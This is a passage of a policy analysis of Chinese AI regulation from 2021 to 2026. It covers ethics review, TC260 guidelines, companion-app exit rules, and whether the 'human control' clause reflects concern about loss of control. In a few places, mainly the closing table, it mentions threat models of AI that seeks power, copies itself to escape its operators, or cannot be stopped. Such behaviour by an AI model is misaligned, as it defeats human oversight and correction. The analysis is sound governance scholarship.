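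Under Article 32 of the measures, authorities investigate violations and punish them under the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The measures set no fines of their own, probably because a ministerial document of this type cannot create penalties in Chinese law. A company that skips the review could face the privacy law's heavy fines if it also mishandles personal data, but would risk less if it handles the data properly.

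The system is also still new. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the industry ministry began a pilot in May 2026 in provinces with national pilot zones for AI. The article lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as increasingly prominent risks.

### Where "controllable and trustworthy" reappears

Article 3 of the 2026 measures requires AI developers to follow seven principles, the last of which is 确保可控可信, "ensuring controllability and trustworthiness". The Governance Committee's 2021 Ethical Norms used the same phrase as the heading of Article 3(4), and the measures' principles on human well-being, fairness and privacy also have counterparts there. The measures do not mention the Ethical Norms, even in their list of legal bases, though that list ends with "other relevant" provisions. Officials were presumably familiar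 with the phrase by then.

The phrase appears again in one of the six matters that reviewers must examine. Under Article 15(3) of the Chinese text, reproduced by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, reviewers must check whether a model or system is robust enough for open environments, extreme situations and interference. They must also check whether users (使用者) can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies.

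This makes the 2021 heading somewhat more specific. The regulators wrote of users, where the committee had written of humankind (人类), so it is clear who should be able to intervene. It is less clear what they can intervene in, because the Chinese can mean either that users control a system's basic functions or that they have the basic means of controlling it. An agent that users can pause, but whose work they cannot undo, would meet the requirement on either reading.

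Reviewers must consider the question, but the measures do not specify what answer is good enough, or whether one bad answer means rejection. The draft called for timely remedial measures to be possible in an emergency, whereas the final version calls for a plan. Even so, the law firm Han Kun considers that the measures turn abstract ethical principles into procedural thresholds that others can check. A developer must now write down how people will keep control of a system before building it, which Article 3(4) did not require.

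Geopolitechs goes further and reports that ride-hailing and food delivery platforms must now let humans override their algorithms, to prevent the "algorithmic exploitation" of workers. The measures it translates contain no such provision. They instruct reviewers to check for algorithmic exploitation, which would cover the delivery riders whom Zeng Yi discussed in 2020. But the requirement on user control would not obviously help those riders, because the user of the scheduling system is the platform, which may be content with how the system works.

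### TC260's guidelines of May 2026

Six weeks after the industry ministry's announcement, TC260 released its Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0. It had published a draft on 17 April 2026 and accepted comments for only nine days, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). The drafters included Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek.

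The guidelines list nine principles, including all seven from the ethics review measures in the same order. TC260 added agile governance and inclusive sharing, which both appear in the committee's 2019 text. It explained each principle in a few words. SESEC's translation of the official interpretation gives the explanation of controllability and trustworthiness as "Control Remains with Humans". Maintaining human control is also the first of the minimum requirements.

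TC260 also named a threat to humanity's position, which the Governance Committee had avoided doing. The official interpretation lists six effects of AI applications, starting with "A Challenge to Human Dominance". The others are disruption of public order, over-reliance and disconnection, polarisation and discrimination, violations of personal safety and privacy, and stress on ecosystems. "Dominance" suggests a rivalry between humans and machines. The World Internet Conference (2026), an organisation based in Beijing, describes the same document in milder English, saying that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans".

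The guidelines call for human control, emergency response and intervention at key stages. They also call for people to keep "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" in key processes, so that AI does not replace too much human decision-making. They advise users to treat AI as "a tool to assist real life". Mok's *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* summarizes the advice as avoiding blind reliance on AI and retaining human judgment.

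These remedies suit a gradual loss of authority, in which people hand over more and more decisions because it is convenient. Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the standards institute that helped to draft the guidelines, similarly connected increasingly autonomous AI with job displacement, responsibility for decisions and emotional dependence, which he saw as challenges to human agency. This concern is closer to Article 1 of the 2019 Joint Pledge, on AI weakening or replacing humanity's position, than to the danger of a machine copying itself to escape its operators. TC260 had described that danger separately in its AI Safety Governance Framework.

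Under the guidelines, which are advisory, service providers should also guarantee a right to opt out. SESEC describes the guidelines as a summary of existing law and industry practice, meant especially for smaller companies.

### The way out of a companion app

Binding rules on leaving a conversation with AI came in 2026. On 10 April, five agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration issued interim measures, effective 15 July, on services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. The final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa has translated into Japanese, differs from the December 2025 draft on both leaving a service and bringing in a person.

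Under Article 19, providers must offer an easy way to log out. When users ask to leave, through the screen, by voice or by typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. For example, if a user tells a virtual girlfriend that he is going to bed and asks to log out, the app may not have her plead with him to stay. The draft's exit rule applied only to "emotional companionship" services and did not mention voice commands or obstructing users by continuing the conversation.

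The draft had also required a person to take over the conversation (由人工接管对话) when a user explicitly talked of carrying out suicide or self-harm. This would have been a rare case of a Chinese rule requiring a human to replace an AI system mid-task. The final Article 13 dropped this requirement. Providers must now intervene with "necessary measures", such as offering help, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, all of which a company might do with software.

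Regulators may have concluded that companies with millions of users could not find enough trained staff, or that strangers should not read intimate conversations. Neither practical objection would imply that they thought human control unimportant. They also deleted a phrase about preventing "abuse and loss of control" (滥用失控) from Article 3 of the draft. There, 失控 most naturally referred to the services getting out of hand as a social problem, so its removal is weak evidence of how regulators viewed the risk of runaway machines.

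The final text eased the duties on human takeover but increased the penalties. The draft had no fines of its own. Under the final Article 30, where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and ask for a halt to new registrations. If a provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they must order it to stop the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan (about US$15,000 to US$30,000) if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. These sums are small for a large platform because the State Council limits the fines that ministries may introduce without a higher law, and an order to stop the service would do much more harm.

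Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) stresses the rules' narrow scope. Customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, so the rules do not help people who want to get from an ordinary customer-service chatbot to a human.

### How much of Article 3(4) has legal force

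Article 3(4) itself remains unenforceable, so the question is how far other rules now do what it asked for.

The right to leave an interaction has gained the most legal force. Companion apps must honor it or face sanctions, and Article 17 of the 2022 rules comes close to this for recommendation feeds. Regulators had their own reasons in both cases: addiction and emotional dependence for companion apps in 2026, and complaints about profiling for feeds in 2021. For most other AI services, including the work assistants that Chinese companies are now adopting, the right has no force beyond ordinary contract and consumer law.

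The right to refuse AI is legally binding only in some cases. Users can avoid recommendations based on profiling, and the 2021 privacy law lets people refuse some fully automated decisions. But providers don't have to offer a service without AI to people who decline it. A loan applicant rejected by an algorithm is in the same position as in 2021, unless the lender chooses to follow TC260's advice.

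The principle of "full autonomous decision-making power" has made little progress in regulation. The privacy law's rule on automated decisions predates the Ethical Norms, though by only five weeks. The one related proposal that would have had a person take over from the machine was left out of the 2026 rules. Ethics reviewers now ask whether users can intervene, which protects the ability to decide, but only when a developer seeks approval.

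Institutions have acquired the power to halt a system, but no individual has acquired a right to do so. An ethics committee can suspend a development project, regulators can order a companion service to close, and under Article 24 of the companion rules a provider that discovers a major safety risk in its own service must restrict the service or stop offering it. This is more workable than a right held by humankind, but it depends on the institution noticing the danger, and the rules on review do not specifically require a reliable off-switch.

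The exact words of the human control clause have spread furthest in diplomacy, where they are not binding. Ethics reviewers apply the heading above the clause, 可控可信 ("controllable and trustworthy"), as a criterion with no minimum standard. To punish a company because its AI was no longer "under human control", a regulator would have to find another law that the company had broken.

No authority is publicly known to have punished anyone for breaching the clause. Accounts of the 2022 off-switch describe apps adding the setting rather than regulators imposing penalties, although foreign reports could easily miss minor cases. The ethics review measures were only entering their pilot phase in May 2026, and no penalty under them appears to have been reported since.

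The companion rules had the most dramatic effect, though no penalties were reported. ByteDance and Alibaba said they would remove user-created companions from their Doubao and Qwen apps on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Both companies cited uncertainty about the new rules, and many users were unhappy (Lv, 2026, *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*). According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), millions of people had formed relationships with these companions and had ten days' notice of the removal.

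## Whether the commitments amount to concern about loss of control

The human control clause has hardly any legal force, but this does not show what worried its drafters, because governments sometimes publish weak texts about things they fear. Readers have explained the Ethical Norms in four ways. Some think the Governance Committee was addressing existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, without using the term. Others see official rhetoric with little substance, or a code that protects users from large technology companies. Analysts of Chinese politics suspect that human control means control by the party-state. More than one explanation may be partly right, since a committee can have several motives, but each leads a reader to expect different things in the text.

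### Existential risk without the name

Some people outside China who worry about human extinction found that a surprisingly large part of the Ethical Norms bears on that risk. Their case rests on several provisions taken together. AI activities should follow the common values of humankind. Humans keep the power to decide and to suspend a system, and AI must always stay under their control. Officials should prepare for the worst outcome and build an early warning mechanism (Article 8), researchers should examine their own work and avoid research that violates ethics (Article 10), and developers should work towards systems that people can verify and predict (Article 12). The norms apply to nearly everyone involved with AI in China, from ministries to private individuals. They do not mention runaway AI, but the drafting committee might have written them to guard against it.

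The drafters' reputation supports this interpretation. Zeng Yi often talked with foreign researchers on existential risk, and some who met him were convinced that he cared. In 2019, TechNode wrote of the team behind the Beijing Principles that "there's every reason to believe they mean what they say".

*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022) quotes a 2019 interview in which Zeng called human-centred AI principles "somewhat short-sighted". He thought they neglected humanity's relationship with nature and would be quite inappropriate if future AI systems became self-conscious or moral agents, in which case humans would have to change as well. Zeng was clearly thinking about advanced AI, but keeping humans permanently in command was hardly his main aim. His good faith is therefore weak evidence that the human control clause expresses fear of losing that command.

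The cumulative argument also relies on passages selected from 25 articles, leaving out those on data quality, intellectual property, monopolies and equal access. Most of the selected passages have ordinary uses. A bank wants its credit software to be verifiable and predictable regardless of any concern about superintelligence, and a privacy scandal is reason enough to ask researchers to examine their own work. Adding up provisions strengthens the case only if some of them would be unusual in an ordinary ethics code. The best candidate is the right to suspend an AI system at any time, together with the word "always" in the clause that follows it.

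### How familiar the worry was in China

The committee would not have needed foreign advice to think about machines displacing people. On 1 January 2021, Zhu searched China's main database of academic journals for 人工智能伦理 (AI ethics), limiting the search to articles published from 2011 to 2020 in journals in a leading social-science index. The search returned 328 articles, 289 of them from 2020. Zhu removed the irrelevant ones, read the remaining 262 line by line and categorized the ethical issues they raised.

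Privacy had the most entries (99), followed by equality (95), threats to human agency (88), responsibility (58) and security (50). The agency category included whether AGI should count as a moral agent and what would happen in a "singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people. These scholars cited AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go, more often than any other AI case, with 28 entries against eight for the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. Long-term questions were therefore a normal part of Chinese academic writing on AI ethics while the committee was preparing its norms.

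These figures are weaker evidence about concern over loss of control than they may seem. The agency category also included whether someone can marry an AI, which is unrelated to stopping one. Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences. Zhu acknowledges that the search may have missed articles that used the word "governance", and it would also have missed engineers who wrote about AI 安全 (safety or security) without mentioning ethics.

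The scholars who took the long view also disagreed about human primacy. One school insisted on keeping humans at the centre, while another held that Eastern traditions imply a different relationship between people and AI. Song Bing, for example, argued that Confucianism, Buddhism and Daoism all have roots that are not human-centred, and that Chinese people are therefore less afraid of AI as a moral agent. The human control clause and the article on final responsibility match the human-centred view. The committee could have adopted that view because it believed that humans should come first, without expecting machines to threaten them.

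Chinese military circles discussed a danger closer to loss of control. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, studied a wide range of policy documents against their political background. They identified three major risks in the Chinese debate on military AI:

- uncertainty about human involvement and control once AI-based weapons are in use
- a lack of clear norms for how states may use such weapons
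- misperception or unintended escalation

Some members of the People's Liberation Army expected AI to outpace human decision-making on the battlefield. A machine that acts too fast for people to correct is out of their control while the fighting lasts, even if it has no aims of its own. China's 2021 position paper on military AI is part of this debate. The Ethical Norms are a civilian code and contain nothing about speed.

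### Official prose with little behind it

Sceptics read the same articles and find little beyond advice to do good and avoid harm. They argue that a government worried about AI would act differently, perhaps by setting up a body to review AI research, stopping the publication of dangerous results and classifying them as state secrets. The Chinese state has the means to do this and is willing to use secrecy, yet the committee asked for self-discipline. People who know Chinese official documents also recognise the articles as a common type, in which a ministry lists approved values to show that it has attended to a subject.

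A later assessment gives the sceptics some support. In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer judged that China's rhetoric on AI safety had been "predominantly symbolic" and that China gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks in both words and practice.

One reply to the suggestion that the norms were public relations is that they were meant for domestic use. The ministry published them on its own website and issued no official English translation, so they were probably not written to impress foreigners. But the ministry may still have wanted to look diligent to its own superiors.

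A better reply is that vague official requests are riskier to ignore in China. A large company in the United States can usually ignore one, but Chinese officials who think a company has misbehaved need little written basis to act against it. Vague wording may therefore have been enough for the committee's purposes. But no authority is known to have used the human control clause against a company, and the argument weakens with each year that passes without a case.

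The wording of the norms is harder for the sceptics to explain. If the committee had merely been repeating approved phrases, it could have copied the fifth of its 2019 principles, on safety and controllability, but it added decision-making power, rights to refuse, leave and suspend, and final human responsibility. Much of this had precedents, since CAICT's security researchers had already written of constant control by a human operator, and the new privacy law dealt with refusing automated decisions. But the committee chose to combine these elements in a code that did not need them. The norms may therefore contain a decision about who should have authority over AI, even if their style is formulaic.

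Vague or weak commitments are little evidence of a lack of concern about loss of control. In its *National AI Strategy*, published three days before the Ethical Norms, the British government mentions the "long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose aims conflict with people's, but it mostly promises to assess that risk and understand it better. The Chinese committee did not name the danger, though it did propose an early warning mechanism.

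### Whether human control was a stock phrase worldwide

Readers can learn almost nothing about the people who wrote a code of AI ethics from a clause that every such code contains. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), a study from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other organisations and sorted their contents into eight themes. All 36 covered fairness and non-discrimination. Human control of technology appeared in 69 per cent, or about 25 documents, making it one of the two least common themes. This theme includes human review of automated decisions, the ability to opt out of them, and more general statements about control.

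By this measure, human control was common but optional, and nearly a third of drafters had left it out. Another comparison, by Jobin and colleagues, also suggests it was optional. As Zhu summarises it, codes around the world had converged on five principles, which did not include human control: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy.

In China the phrase was more common, at least in business. According to MERICS, Baidu, Tencent and Megvii all stressed human oversight in their own AI principles, along with robustness, privacy and accountability. Tencent's 2018 principles call for AI to be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. For these companies, a controllable product was chiefly one that worked as intended and that customers could trust, so the term could have passed from industry into the norms without any concern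 about AI escaping human control.

Similarly worded principles may also carry different commitments. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne, who were uneasy about the "presumed consensualism" around AI principles, compared the committee's eight principles of 2019 with those of the EU's expert group. They found much the same concepts but softer verbs in the Chinese principles, such as "continuously improve" for transparency. Wright (2022), summarizing their paper, also concludes that the two approaches only seem similar at first.

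The contrast in verbs does not extend to the human control clause, which the committee wrote in 2021 with the strong verb 确保 ("ensure") and the word "always". Here the Chinese wording is stricter than that of the EU's experts, who allowed for different degrees of oversight. The theme's worldwide popularity can explain why the committee mentioned human control, but not why it left out every qualification.

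The missing qualifications could mean that the committee thought the matter too important for exceptions, or that it had not thought much about practice. The second seems more likely, because the committee did add a qualification ("in accordance with laws and regulations") to the duty to help people intervene, which suppliers would actually have to carry out.

### Protection for users and restraint on large companies

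Shen linked the norms to Beijing's campaign against large technology companies. The rights to refuse and to leave, the duties on suppliers and the ban on monopolies all fit this explanation.

Chinese academics had been asking for such measures. The equality problem mentioned most often in Zhu's sample was 大数据杀熟, which Zhu translates as "big data backstabbing", in which online shops use algorithms to profile customers and charge them different prices for the same product. Many scholars also feared that AI would help technology companies become monopolies. Most of those who wanted clearer accountability thought companies should bear more of it. More articles called for new laws (69) than for new ethical principles (52).

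The campaign against technology companies accounts well for Articles 14 to 19 and for two of the three rights in Article 3(4), but poorly for the right to suspend a system, final human responsibility and the human control clause. A code concerned with protecting customers would more naturally offer a refund or a complaints office than a right to suspend a system that other people also use.

### Control by the party-state

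MERICS offers a political explanation of Chinese AI ethics in general. In its view, the Communist Party puts state control and political security before individual rights, and discusses the ethics of algorithms in terms of the collective, which the party-state claims only it can legitimately represent. According to MERICS, "societal security" in the 2019 principles implies keeping society stable, and "human-machine harmony" may signal an intention to prepare people for more monitoring by AI. If the party speaks for the collective, a right that belongs to humankind as a whole rather than to individuals can easily become one that the party exercises.

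Roberts and colleagues found the same asymmetry in privacy. The Chinese principles resembled those of Europe and North America, but the researchers expected different results because the institutions differ. China's privacy rules restrained companies, while broad exceptions for security, health and "significant public interests" left the government free to collect data. Courts could not be relied on to narrow those exceptions because they are subordinate to the legislature and, through it, to the party.

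The rights in Article 3(4) have the same gap. Someone who walks past a police facial-recognition camera cannot refuse the service, leave the interaction or suspend the system. The norms apply to officials, and Article 7 contains a warning against abusing their power, but passers-by cannot invoke it.

Surveillance in Xinjiang shows that human control of AI is compatible with repression. MERICS reports that AI plays a large role in the repression of Uighurs there, but that people still decide whom to designate a terrorist. A police force that works this way would satisfy the human control clause more fully than many commercial services do. The committee's wording protects human authority over AI, but does not protect people from abuse of that authority.

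Later regulation has kept both aims. Introducing its translation of the 2025 draft on AI ethics review, CSET summarised the purpose of the reviews as confirming that technology does not endanger human lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The wording is CSET's, not the draft's, but it fits the draft's attention to systems that can mobilise the public.

The political explanation has two weaknesses as an account of the Ethical Norms. First, MERICS published its analysis in June 2021, three months before the norms appeared, and did not define "controllable". Second, it found "genuine concern for AI ethics" alongside the surveillance. TechNode had similarly thought the Beijing Principles well meant but hard to take seriously in a state that profiles people by ethnicity. Rebecca Arcesati, who wrote the MERICS analysis, evidently saw no contradiction between state control and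 ethical concern. After the norms came out, she told Shen that the state was managing AI's long-term effects with a "heavy-handed model" and that the drafters were "remarkably forward-looking".

The committee could have wanted party control and also feared losing control to machines, since the party could not control a system that nobody could direct. Evidence that the party wants control therefore does not show whether the committee was thinking about AI escaping human control.

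People outside government also took part in the drafting. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022), published by Tsinghua's security centre, describes Chinese policy on AI ethics as the product of a fairly stable group from government, universities and companies, which officials cultivate and lead. Scholars such as Zeng and Huang Tiejun could raise their worries in such a group, but officials would have had most of the influence over which ones reached the final text.

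### Four questions for each text

The rival explanations are hard to compare partly because "concern about loss of control" can be read loosely enough to include worry about a faulty chatbot. The four questions below give readers a way to distinguish concern about a system that deviates from concern about a system that escapes. They do not come from any Chinese or foreign source.

- **Behaviour:** does the text locate the danger in what an AI system does, and not only in hackers, companies or careless users?
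- **Stopping:** does it foresee that people may be unable to stop or correct the system?
- **Scale:** does it treat the harm as society-wide or lasting?
- **Measure:** does it ask for a specific measure against the danger, whether or not the request is binding?

If the answer is yes only to the questions on behaviour and measures, the text shows concern about unreliable machines. The question on stopping distinguishes this from concern about machines escaping control, and the question on scale distinguishes a local accident from a threat to society. The table applies all four questions to the three sets of principles, the Joint Pledge and TC260's 2025 safety framework.

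| Text | Behaviour | Stopping | Scale | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Principles (2019) | Partly: reliability and controllability; names AGI and superintelligence, but not what they might do | No | Partly: AI should always benefit society and nature | No: encourages research |
| Governance Principles (2019) | Partly: controllable systems; unspecified risks of more advanced AI | No | Partly: AI should always benefit society | No: research and anticipation of risks |
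| Ethical Norms (2021) | Partly: human control of AI, but most articles are about people's conduct | No: assumes that a system stops when people suspend it | Partly: worst-case thinking and systemic failures | Yes: suspension, early warning, suppliers' help with intervention |
| Joint Pledge (draft, 2019) | Yes: "loss of system control" | Partly: control is lost, but people can still take over | Partly: AI might replace humanity's position, in a separate article | Yes: supervision and prompt takeover |
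| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Yes: AI seeks power and copies itself | Yes | Yes: threats to human survival | Yes: circuit breakers, one-click control, regular testing |

The Ethical Norms contain more measures than either 2019 set of principles, but they do not describe the danger these measures are meant to prevent. The committee decided who may halt a system but did not address whether the system would stop. This fits a code about authority, in which the threat to human decision-making comes from people who delegate too much to software or use it to avoid responsibility.

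The Joint Pledge comes closer to expressing concern about loss of control than any of the three sets of principles, but it has the least official standing and may never have gone beyond a draft. It was written for companies whose systems could fail, which may be why it addresses what happens when they do.

Some entries are open to dispute. The Ethical Norms' entry under behaviour could be "yes" instead of "partly", because the human control clause is about AI itself. The entry under scale could be "no", since Article 8 refers to ethical risks without describing any harm. Neither change affects the column on stopping, where no provision in the three sets of principles comes near a "yes". The closest is the Beijing Principles' request for ways to revoke services and data in unexpected circumstances, but that too assumes that revocation works.

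The standard was achievable at the time. The Asilomar principles of 2017 are as short as the Chinese ones, but they satisfy the questions on behaviour, scale and measures, and at least implicitly the one on stopping. The 2021 paper on AGI that Huang Tiejun co-wrote satisfies all four.

The absence of a stated danger does not rule out the existential-risk interpretation, because rules seldom state their reasons. A regulation requiring brakes on lifts need not mention a snapped cable. Its purpose is still clear, because the brakes have to work when the cable fails. A measure against the escape of an AI system would similarly have to work without the system's cooperation, or stop people from building or releasing a system that they could not reliably halt, and the committee required neither.

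The 2025 framework does have measures of this kind. Sheehan and Singer considered whether its stronger language was diplomacy and concluded that the framework was mainly for domestic use. TC260 had published an English version and linked the first edition to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but it released the framework during China's own Cybersecurity Week and not at the UN General Assembly a week later. Ten days after the release, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks, and standards based on the first edition had already taken effect. The Ethical Norms had no such programme of standards in 2021.
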